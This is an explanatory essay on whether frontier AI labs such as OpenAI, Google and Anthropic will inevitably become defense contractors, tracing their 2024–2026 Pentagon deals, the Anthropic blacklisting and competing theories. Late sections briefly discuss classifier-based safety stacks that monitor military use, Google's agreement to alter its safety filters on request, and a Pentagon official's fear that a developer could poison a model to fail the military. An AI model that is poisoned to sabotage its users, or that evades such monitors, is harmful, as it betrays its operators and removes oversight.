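# Will frontier AI labs inevitably become defense contractors?

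## What the question means and how AI labs came to military work

Frontier AI labs are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta still barred military use of their models, and Google still had a pledge to keep its AI out of weapons. By autumn 2026, all three companies had dropped these rules or added exceptions. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) was offering its staff models from three leading labs and had expelled a fourth after a dispute over terms.

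People disagree about whether this was bound to happen and how much further it will go. Some argue that AI is becoming strategic infrastructure, meaning that a country's economy and defense rely on it so heavily that the state treats access to it as a security matter. They expect governments to draw every leading lab into defense work. Others argue that a lab can limit what a military does with its models, or turn the work down, and still remain at the frontier.

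### Two senses of "contractor" and three of "inevitable"

In the weak sense, a defense contractor is any company that sells something to a military. In the strong sense, it is a company that depends on the military for much of its revenue or organises itself around military needs. The usual examples are Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) reports that these five receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations. A company's dependence, however, is measured by the military's share of its income, and Boeing also earns money by selling airliners to most of the world. A closer comparison for a software business is Palantir, a data-analysis company that became profitable in 2022 thanks to a surge in military work.

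"Inevitable" is just as slippery. It can attach to any of these claims:

1. Some leading lab will supply the military.
2. Every leading lab will supply the military.
3. Every leading lab will come to depend on the military.

These claims need very different evidence. For some leading lab to supply the military, only one company in a competitive field has to agree, and a rival's refusal may make the contract more attractive. The claim that every leading lab will do so fails if even one stays out and remains a leading lab. If a lab refuses, falls behind and no longer counts as leading, the claim still holds, but it has become a claim that labs lose their position by refusing, and whoever makes it has to show that the refusal caused the fall. A lab could also sell to the Pentagon for decades without becoming dependent on those sales, if they stayed small relative to its other business.

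The labs' turn to defense also does not show that it was inevitable. To call it inevitable, one needs a reason why their other choices would not have lasted.

### Ceilings, prototypes and classified networks

News reports about these deals use three procurement terms that can each make a deal look larger or smaller than it is.

OpenAI's June 2025 contract with the Pentagon has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government can pay under it. That figure made the headlines, but the government legally committed only $1,999,998 at signing, about one percent of the ceiling, according to the Pentagon's notice as reproduced in the contract database HigherGov. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out the gap at the time. Four months later, OpenAI signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training". HigherGov (2025) lists that agreement as fully funded,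 so it started with more committed money than the June contract.

OpenAI's $200 million contract is a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which lets the Pentagon buy outside the standard procurement rules. Since a 2016 change in the law, the Pentagon has been able to move a successful prototype of this kind straight into production without another round of competition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains that production is where companies earn large, steady revenue.

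The military handles secret information on separate computer systems called classified networks. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 covers data up to "secret", and Level 7 is above that. A model on an unclassified network can help an officer draft a travel claim or a logistics plan, while a model on a classified network can work with intelligence reports and operational plans. The step from Level 5 to Level 6 is therefore a better indicator of a lab's role than the size of its contract.

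### From bans to contracts

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as prohibited activities. The company then dropped the ban on military use in general but kept the ban on developing or using weapons, as The Intercept first reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. Its spokesperson later added that the company hoped to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording could leave room to support military operations as long as the work did not involve weapons development, narrowly defined.

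The Pentagon's notice for its June 2025 contract with OpenAI describes prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In its own account, OpenAI wrote about health care for service members, data on purchasing and cyber defense, and added that every use had to comply with its policies.

Llama models are free to download, but Meta's acceptable use policy forbade military applications. In November 2024, the company's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2024), announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The partners he named included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Oracle was using Llama for the routine task of condensing aircraft maintenance documents, while Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta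 kept its general ban on military use but exempted these users, and NDTV reported that the exemption also covered agencies in allied countries such as Britain and Australia.

Anthropic entered military work the same week, through Palantir. On November 7, 2024, the two companies announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, at Impact Level 6. This put Anthropic on classified systems early. In July 2025 the company said Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks", as quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense*.

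Google came last of the four. On February 4, 2025, it replaced its 2018 AI principles, which dated from the year of the staff protests over its Pentagon work on Project Maven, and dropped their promises about weapons and surveillance, Fortune (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should together build AI that "supports national security". It promised to weigh the benefits of each project against the risks, and to consider whether the work needed "bespoke research and development" or could rely on widely available general-purpose technology. That second test resembles the distinction between the two senses of "contractor". A lab that sells the military the same model it sells to everyone else is a contractor in the weak sense, and a good deal of bespoke work would start to move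 it towards the strong one.

All this took less than thirteen months and spanned two presidencies, and in these statements none of the four companies cited a government demand. They wrote about their missions, their customers, American leadership and competition between countries. Company statements are poor evidence of motive, and a lab that expected pressure may have chosen to move first. Still, the companies changed their rules before the large Pentagon awards, and well before the Pentagon punished any lab for its terms. This early period looks more like companies entering a market than like the government forcing them into military work.

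### The awards of July 2025 and the agreements of May 2026

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the Grok models. OpenAI's contract had already been made public in June. The office wanted the labs to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task of several steps rather than answering a single question (CDAO, 2025). The Decoder noted that all four awards were prototype agreements.

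After a lawsuit, the government released more than 400 pages of contract documents. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the labs agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises with officials. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and share datasets for testing models on military tasks. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. This work goes beyond licensing software, but it is far from organising a company around military needs. The government blacked out much of the text, so nobody outside can say how many people or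 how much research the work takes up.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal for its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Gemini as the first model. The Pentagon then sought wider use of AI on classified networks, reaching a deal with xAI in February 2026 and another with OpenAI within days. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that can bar a supplier from defense systems.

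On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports list seven companies because Oracle was added later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was not among them, and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributed its absence to the dispute over safety restrictions.

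The Pentagon called all eight "leading frontier" AI companies, but the label best fits OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI (Warren, 2026). Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle matter to the military chiefly for their cloud services. Nvidia is a chipmaker, although its agreement covers its Nemotron models rather than its chips, according to a source who spoke to the Miami Herald. Reflection had not publicly released any model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren noted when she asked the Pentagon how it had picked the companies. A Pentagon official said that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with contracts to follow. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying.

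### Which labs do military work now

Some leading AI labs have already supplied the military. It is harder to judge whether every leading lab will, but OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic have all made their models available for American defense work at some point since 2024.

Anthropic comes closest to having no Pentagon work today. On September 10, 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", so it had depended on the lab it then expelled. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*,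 2026).

But Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military, with restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its case is therefore some evidence about a lab that insists on limits and loses the military as a customer. It is weaker evidence about a lab that never takes military work, which none of the five labs has tried since 2024.

The table shows where each of them stood in the autumn of 2026. The entries on GenAI.mil draw on *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Maven, in the first row, is Palantir's system for battlefield awareness and target recognition.

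| Lab | Route into military work | Position in autumn 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its general military ban, January 2024; Pentagon award of up to $200 million, 2025 | Classified-network agreement; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil since August 2026 and in use on Maven; $3.5 million Cyber Command agreement | War Department; Vincent; HigherGov |
| Google | Dropped its weapons pledge, February 2025; award of up to $200 million, July 2025 | Classified-network agreement; Gemini on GenAI.mil since December 2025 | War Department; Vincent |
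| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Award of up to $200 million, July 2025; classified deal, February 2026 | Classified-network agreement; Grok on GenAI.mil since August 2026 | Warren; Vincent |
| Meta | Opened Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors, November 2024 | Llama reaches agencies through partners; Meta has no part in the July 2025 awards or the May 2026 agreements | Clegg; CDAO; War Department |
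| Anthropic | Claude offered through Palantir, November 2024; award of up to $200 million, July 2025 | Excluded as a supply chain risk; about 90% of classified work moved to other models by September 10 | Vincent; Reuters |

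## The case that states will draw every leading lab into defense

Most of the leading labs took up military work before any government publicly pressed them to, so their record alone cannot show that they had no choice. People who call the outcome inevitable need an argument about how states behave. At its strongest, it runs as follows:

1. General-purpose models improve analysis and planning in nearly every part of a military, from supply depots to intelligence staffs.
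2. Military advantage depends heavily on analysis and planning.
3. Rival states will use these models.
4. No state will leave such a capability outside its reach.
5. So every leading lab will become a supplier to its state's military.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and a later section examines the gains that militaries have measured. The Pentagon buys as if both were true. In its July 2025 contracts, it asked for prototypes that "improve military advantage", according to documents that The Intercept obtained. Few people dispute premise 3, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build capable models.

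These three premises give a state a strong reason to want frontier models, but governments go without many useful things because they cost too much, voters object or the law forbids them. The argument needs premise 4 to get from a strong reason to "inevitably."

This is also the vaguest premise. A state might have AI "within its reach" if its military can buy one good model, if it can buy the best model, or if it can call on every company that makes one. Only the last reading supports the claim that states will draw in every leading lab. A government that insisted on having every leading lab within its reach would probably not have expelled Anthropic. Officials did consider a stronger kind of reach, though. Anthropic said they had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make it remove its safeguards.

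### What makes an asset strategic

Much of the support for premise 4 comes from the idea that AI is "strategic", a word that people in this debate seldom define. Two political scientists, Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition in the form of a product:

Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. Where the externality is large, companies and individual military services acting in their own interests will handle the asset badly from the nation's point of view. "Nationalization" here means how far the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

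Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily make or acquire it, so its externality is close to zero and it doesn't need attention from national leaders. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, would be enormously hard for a competitor to match, but its benefits will spread across many countries, so it scores low on nationalization.

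Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an externality can arise. With "cumulative" assets, such as aircraft engines, early leaders gain an advantage that others struggle to overcome. Other assets create "dependency" because supply is concentrated and an enemy could cut it off, as when a British blockade stopped Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates for explosives in the First World War. "Infrastructure" assets improve so many other activities that no single company or military service can collect all the gains, so each invests too little. Ding and Dafoe's examples include railroads, electricity between 1890 and 1920, and radar. The German navy had an early lead in radar but did not share its work with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected incoming British bombers, but no fighters took off to intercept them.

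They consider the infrastructure logic the most central one for AI. Applied to today's frontier models, the formula works out roughly like this.

Frontier models are very important if premises 1 and 2 are right, and their civilian uses would make them so even if the military gains were modest.

The externality is also substantial, because a lab earns subscription and usage fees while much of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. The same thing happens between services within a military. In the 1980s, the Pentagon's weapons systems used some 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to impose a common language, Ada, but the services resisted, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on common software standards. A navy office that buys an AI tool for its own paperwork has as little reason to care whether the army can use it.

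Nationalization, meaning how far the gains stay within one country, is harder to score. The gains stay largely at home when a lab keeps its best model on its own servers, where it can deny a rival country access, but not when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama. Ding and Dafoe expected that any military would struggle to hold a long lead in uses that build directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance. They thought leads might last longer in advanced weapons, where engineers have to fit AI into a more complex system.

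So frontier models, and closed ones in particular, probably count as strategic. This supports premise 4 less than it might seem, because the theory concerns what governments should treat as strategic, and governments often get this wrong. American officials in the 1980s counted cash registers and weighing scales in their figures for "high-tech" trade but overlooked a clothing company, Avtex, that was the only producer of a rayon fiber needed for missiles and rockets. When Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, the government had to help negotiate a deal to keep it open.

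As the Avtex case shows, depending on a sole supplier can alarm a government even when the supplier is a domestic company with no interest in war. The Pentagon was in that position while it depended on Anthropic for classified work. But a government can reduce that dependence by finding other suppliers. As more labs offer models of similar quality, each lab becomes easier to replace, and frontier models become more like machine guns, which a military must have but can get from several places. Competition between labs therefore makes it more likely that some lab will sell to the military, but reduces the need for every lab to do so. The argument for drawing in a particular lab is strongest when that lab is well ahead of the rest.

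### Aschenbrenner, Thompson and Srnicek

Three writers have defended versions of the inevitability argument, each with a different account of why labs and the state will come together.

The boldest forecast comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner presents this as a description of what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. He expects capabilities to keep jumping until officials are frightened and the government moves all at once, as it did over Covid in spring 2020 and over the atomic bomb in December 1941. He also expects a few hundred researchers to move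 to a secure site and the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge into the effort.

Aschenbrenner argues that the government will draw the labs into defense for reasons beyond military planning. He says that no private company can protect a superintelligent model from the full force of Chinese espionage, and that the public will not let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command what amounts to the most powerful weapon in existence. Under a government project, the labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being nationalized outright.

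That makes Aschenbrenner's version the only one of the three that clearly predicts contractors in the strong sense. It also depends the most on future capabilities. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, noted that the essay relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Even so, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed, but the Pentagon's approach in 2026 looks different. The Pentagon made separate deals with companies that still compete with one another, and it threw out one of the labs that a merger would presumably have included.

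The comparison with nuclear weapons has another problem. As Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote, private companies help make components for these weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one. If a model were as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, the state might take it over entirely, and "defense contractor" would no longer be a good description of what was left of the lab.

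*Anthropic and Alignment*, by Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, appeared in March 2026, days after the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do to the countries that hold them. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that controls it and sets terms for its use is building an "independent power structure" that no government with an army will tolerate. He sees only two possible outcomes. Either Anthropic lets Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

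The palatable option in this choice concerns who decides, so a lab could accept the government's authority completely and still sell nothing to the military. Thompson also concedes that current models obviously do not rival the US military, and that one could say the dispute was ending as it should, with the Pentagon replacing Anthropic's models with someone else's. Both concessions weaken the argument as a forecast, the second because replacing a supplier is ordinary procurement that the supplier survives.

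Others accept Thompson's starting point but stop well short of the conclusion. The think tank CNAS (2026) judged that Anthropic "overreached" by asking for restrictions beyond those in law, yet wanted the labs' technical knowledge to inform the government's own rules. AEI, another think tank, thought it reasonable for the state to determine lawful military use, but denied that this entitles the Pentagon to retaliate against a company that refuses a deal. Thompson would answer that states do what they have the power to do. That may be true of international politics, where nobody can enforce the law against a great power. But inside the United States, courts and Congress can sometimes stop the executive, so applying the same reasoning there needs further argument.

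According to Public Seminar's review (2026), Nick Srnicek argues in *Silicon Empires* (2026) that AI companies need land, water, minerals and energy for their data centers on a scale that they can obtain only with help from the state. The government can secure supply chains abroad, cut taxes and override local opposition. Silicon Valley has therefore given up its old preference for free trade and a distant government. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), another review of the book, emphasises Pentagon funding, though OpenAI's award began with very little committed money.

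Dependence on the state is a more plausible explanation of the events of 2024 and 2025 than a frightened government, because it explains why companies would move before anyone ordered them to. A company that needs permits, power lines and favorable trade policy has reasons to be useful to the people who grant them. It still has some choice about how to be useful, and Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can need the state and still reject some of its terms.

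Srnicek also expects the companies' interests to differ. Nvidia and Amazon, which sell hardware and computing services worldwide, favor open trade and calmer diplomacy. Startups such as OpenAI gain more from a nationalist policy that keeps foreign rivals away from American infrastructure. Public Seminar describes the resulting alliance between technology companies and the state as "fragile and transient". Srnicek therefore gives a reason for labs to drift towards the military but does not claim that they must.

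### Infrastructure without arms makers

Even if premise 4 is true and a state insists on having every frontier model within reach, it won't necessarily hire every lab. Electricity is clearly strategic infrastructure, yet power companies are not arms makers. Governments regulate their prices and safety, decide who gets power first in a shortage, and in many countries own the grid outright.

Each of these tools would affect an AI lab differently. Regulation could dictate how a lab guards its models and which countries it may sell to, even if the military never used them. Priority access would give the military first claim on computing power when it ran short, but would make the lab a supplier only in the weak sense. Public ownership would make the lab part of the state. China's government has brought technology companies under control without contracts. From late 2020, according to Public Seminar,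 it fined them, refused mergers and blocked the $34 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company.

Power companies routinely sell electricity to army bases, which makes them defense contractors in the weak sense. If frontier models become this kind of infrastructure, every leading lab could supply the military just as routinely, as one large customer among many. The analogy does not support the claim that labs will depend on the military or organise themselves around it.

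The utility model is less reassuring for a lab that wants to refuse defense work. A power company generally has to serve everyone in its area, regardless of what they use the electricity for. A government that regulated labs as utilities might impose the same duty on them. A lab would then lose its right to set limits even while remaining a civilian business. A later section covers what existing law allows.

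The comparison with a power company also fails at a technical level. A power company supplies the same current to a barracks as to a hospital, whereas a lab decides through training what its model will and will not help with. A military may want a version that refuses less, or one that engineers have adapted to its data and classified networks. The more of this tailoring the military needs, the less the lab resembles a power company.

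A state can get something it badly wants from labs without any announced purchase, as an event in December 2026 shows. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. Both companies backed the National Security Agency's call to move quickly to newer encryption standards, and brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

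Anthropic worked with the government on a highly sensitive security matter even though the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had excluded the company earlier in the year. Anthropic's involvement is stronger evidence than OpenAI's, because OpenAI was already a Pentagon supplier. The statement neither mentions nor rules out a contract or payment, but the government gained real influence through early warning and a say over publication.

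This form of help is limited, however, because the labs shared a discovery, and the statement does not say that any agency could run the unreleased models on its own problems. Premise 1 is about daily help with analysis and planning, which requires continuing access to a working model. A military usually needs a contract for that, either with the lab or with a company that resells its models. The cryptography case therefore shows that labs can serve national security without a sale, but it does not show whether a state would be satisfied with that for long.

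### Leicht's objection and the reply

Another objection is that predicting this outcome helps bring it about. Leicht made this case in March 2025 in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. "Securitisation" here means moving decisions about a technology from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment. It comes in degrees, from consumer electronics at the low end to the Manhattan Project at the high end.

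Leicht saw little sign at the time that the United States was moving far along this scale. Pentagon spending on AI labs was tiny by defense standards. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The state also had no need to fund progress that private investors were already paying for, and heavy intervention would have been expensive and unpopular with the governing coalition's technology wing. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, if the market supplies enough of an asset by itself, the externality shrinks and the case for state action weakens.

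Leicht suggests that so many people treated securitisation as settled because they stood to gain from it. Established labs could use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers. Companies selling AI to the military would look like better investments. Safety advocates could win over Republicans who would never regulate an ordinary commercial product but might agree to control a strategic one. Everyone else then rewrote proposals and renamed institutes to fit the trend they thought they saw, and in doing so made it real.

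Such language was turned against Anthropic in the 2026 dispute. The company had helped to argue that frontier AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear proliferation. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) observes that the government then used the same logic against Anthropic, arguing that a technology that powerful could not be left to a private company. Thompson's essay draws the same conclusion from Amodei's remark about North Korea. This doesn't establish that the rhetoric caused the designation, since the Pentagon had a practical quarrel with Anthropic over contract terms, but the rhetoric did make its opponents' argument easier to make.

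The natural reply to Leicht is that some capabilities matter to security however people describe them. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 lie in the underlying mathematics and, as the two labs put it, "have always existed". Once models could find them, any competent government would have wanted to know. The labs also pointed out that theirs "are not the only research labs", so treating AI as purely civilian in America would not stop others from looking. Leicht did concede that a shock or a large enough gain in capability could make intervention nearly unavoidable.

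The evidence of low government involvement is also out of date. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has signed deals with most of the leading labs and blacklisted one of them. Unfortunately, these events fit both accounts, because a government would have done such things whether it was responding to real capabilities or to two years of hearing that it was bound to do them.

The cryptography case distinguishes the two accounts better because its security problem plainly did not depend on how people talked about it. That problem made government involvement close to unavoidable but did not determine what form it took, and the involvement made public was disclosure and consultation. The reply to Leicht therefore rebuts the suggestion that states could simply have ignored AI, but it does not show that they will contract with every lab.

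Leicht's precedents are computers and the internet, which matter enormously to governments but come mostly from private companies. The internet is especially awkward for the inevitability argument because it grew partly out of the US military-funded ARPAnet, yet the companies that run it today are still mostly commercial. Leicht doubted, though, that the securitisation of the AI industry would be reversed. Once information is secret, a few companies hold protected positions and the Pentagon has a budget line to defend, those companies and the Pentagon have reasons to resist change. A lab with real alternatives in 2024 could have far fewer by 2030, even if the technology itself had not forced the change.

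## The case that labs can set limits or decline

People who think labs still have real alternatives may have any of three in mind. A lab could refuse military work altogether, sell to the military but forbid certain uses, or permit any lawful use and rely on safeguards that it builds and runs itself. Only refusing altogether keeps a lab from being a contractor even in the weak sense, because a lab that chooses either of the other options is still selling to the Pentagon and only disputing the terms.

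Setting limits on defense work is easily confused with declining it. Employees at rival labs rallied to Anthropic in 2026 because it had stood up to the Pentagon, but Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks.

### Refusing the work

No leading lab argues for staying out of military work, so the case for it comes from employees, researchers and campaigners. Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, in 2023 and first worked on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Her resignation letter went further and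 called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a net evil", an objection that no contract clause could meet.

Some of her colleagues have sought the same result collectively. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the Communication Workers Union, the staff wanted to stop the Pentagon and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. They also asked Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individual staff refuse projects on moral grounds. Those further demands would allow some military work, so even this campaign combines refusal with limits.

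A practical argument for refusing classified work, even for people who don't oppose war, is that a lab may be unable to enforce limits on how its model is used. On April 27, more than 600 Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The organisers thought this language was unenforceable because outsiders can't see classified work and Pentagon policy bars them from imposing controls on its AI systems. If they are right, a lab controls only whether to supply the model. One organiser therefore wanted Google to reject classified work "entirely for now".

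That letter did not object to unclassified work. Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups also stopped short of total refusal in a joint statement of June 2026. CADE Project's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* says they want companies to stop selling AI for "kill chains", the steps from identifying a target to attacking it. They warn that human review becomes a formality if software produces targets faster than anyone can examine them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to generative AI in targeting because it fabricates outputs, and thinks talk of companies' "red lines" distracts from this. Her objection will weaken as models become more accurate, but the Google employees' objection won't, because greater accuracy doesn't make a model on a classified network any easier for its maker to observe.

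Few people argue that labs should refuse all defense work, even software that summarizes maintenance records. The arguments for refusing are strongest for classified work and targeting, where the Pentagon also most wants the labs' help.

### Amodei's two exceptions

Amodei starts from nearly the opposite premise to Liguori's. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 26, 2026), he writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the work Claude already does. He accepts that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. But he asks for two exceptions, which he defends on different grounds.

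He argues that the law on mass domestic surveillance lags behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, so allowing these purchases did limited harm when nobody had the staff to piece the records together. But a capable model can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population.

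Amodei's main argument on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, is that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. He concedes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. Better models and better oversight would remove the reason for this exception, while the surveillance exception would still apply however much the models improved.

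Amodei adds that, as far as Anthropic knows, neither exception has slowed the military's use of Claude. The two sides were therefore arguing about future uses. If no mission had yet needed the forbidden uses, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the limits, but the limits would not yet have prevented much either.

He also calls the choice of suppliers "the Department's prerogative" and promises a smooth handover if the Pentagon chooses another supplier. His position is more modest than his critics often acknowledge, because Anthropic was claiming a right to decide what it would supply and left the Pentagon free to buy the rest from someone else.

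### Lawful use with the lab's own safeguards

OpenAI signed its classified agreement the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names the same two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Yet the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI relies mainly on engineering to reconcile that term with its red lines.

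The models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates and can update. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check how people are using a model. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances monitor the work. OpenAI does not install the models on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need models installed that way.

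The best argument for the approach is that a company that runs the system can check whether the customer is obeying the usage policy, instead of relying on the customer to do so. OpenAI also had political reasons. It thought the military needed strong models, wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs, and believed that AI companies had to work closely with the democratic process.

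The newsletter writer thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, pointed out that Anthropic already had classifiers, model refusals and engineers on site, so technical safeguards were not an alternative to its written limits. If OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful request that crosses one of the company's red lines, OpenAI has imposed a restriction much like Anthropic's, only in software. If the stack never blocks such a request, the red lines add nothing to the law, though the stack can still catch unlawful use and the cloud requirement still limits where the model can run. OpenAI's position therefore depends on the Pentagon tolerating refusals that its officials say they will not tolerate from a vendor.

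A lab's ability to set limits also depends on keeping control of its safeguards. When Google made its own "any lawful purpose" deal in April, DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said the company had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request and had no veto over how the government used its AI (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Under those terms, Google could do little to limit that use.

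### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon's reply rests partly on democratic authority. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations. He would not let a company add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the contract gives the supplier a say in this, an unelected executive helps decide how the country fights, and voters cannot remove that executive as they can a president.

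The rest of the reply is that limits could put soldiers' lives at risk. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael describes a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little for a human operator to tell reliably what to shoot at, and a laser that shoots down drones by itself while the soldiers on a base sleep. Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but Michael did not want to negotiate case by case because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. In a case nobody foresaw, the model might refuse a commander's request in the middle of an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also feared a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military. He was open to safeguards but wanted them "tuned for military applications".

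The point about unforeseen cases is a good one, because any list of forbidden uses will fit some future situation badly. But it supports a broad permission for missile defense much better than one for bulk surveillance, since a model's refusal to search Americans' browsing records would not cause deaths on a base within 90 seconds. Yet the disagreement over surveillance may have caused the talks to fail. Drawing partly on private sources, thezvi reported that the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons, and that the Pentagon insisted on analysis of large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Michael himself complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people".

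The podcaster Rob Wiblin answers the democratic argument by saying that a company that declines to do something is deciding its own conduct, not the government's. He adds that a state that can compel anyone to work on anything is not a good example of democracy. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost two Americans favored letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products for every one who wanted the military to be free of such limits. The poll suggests that such limits are popular, but this does not give a company public authority.

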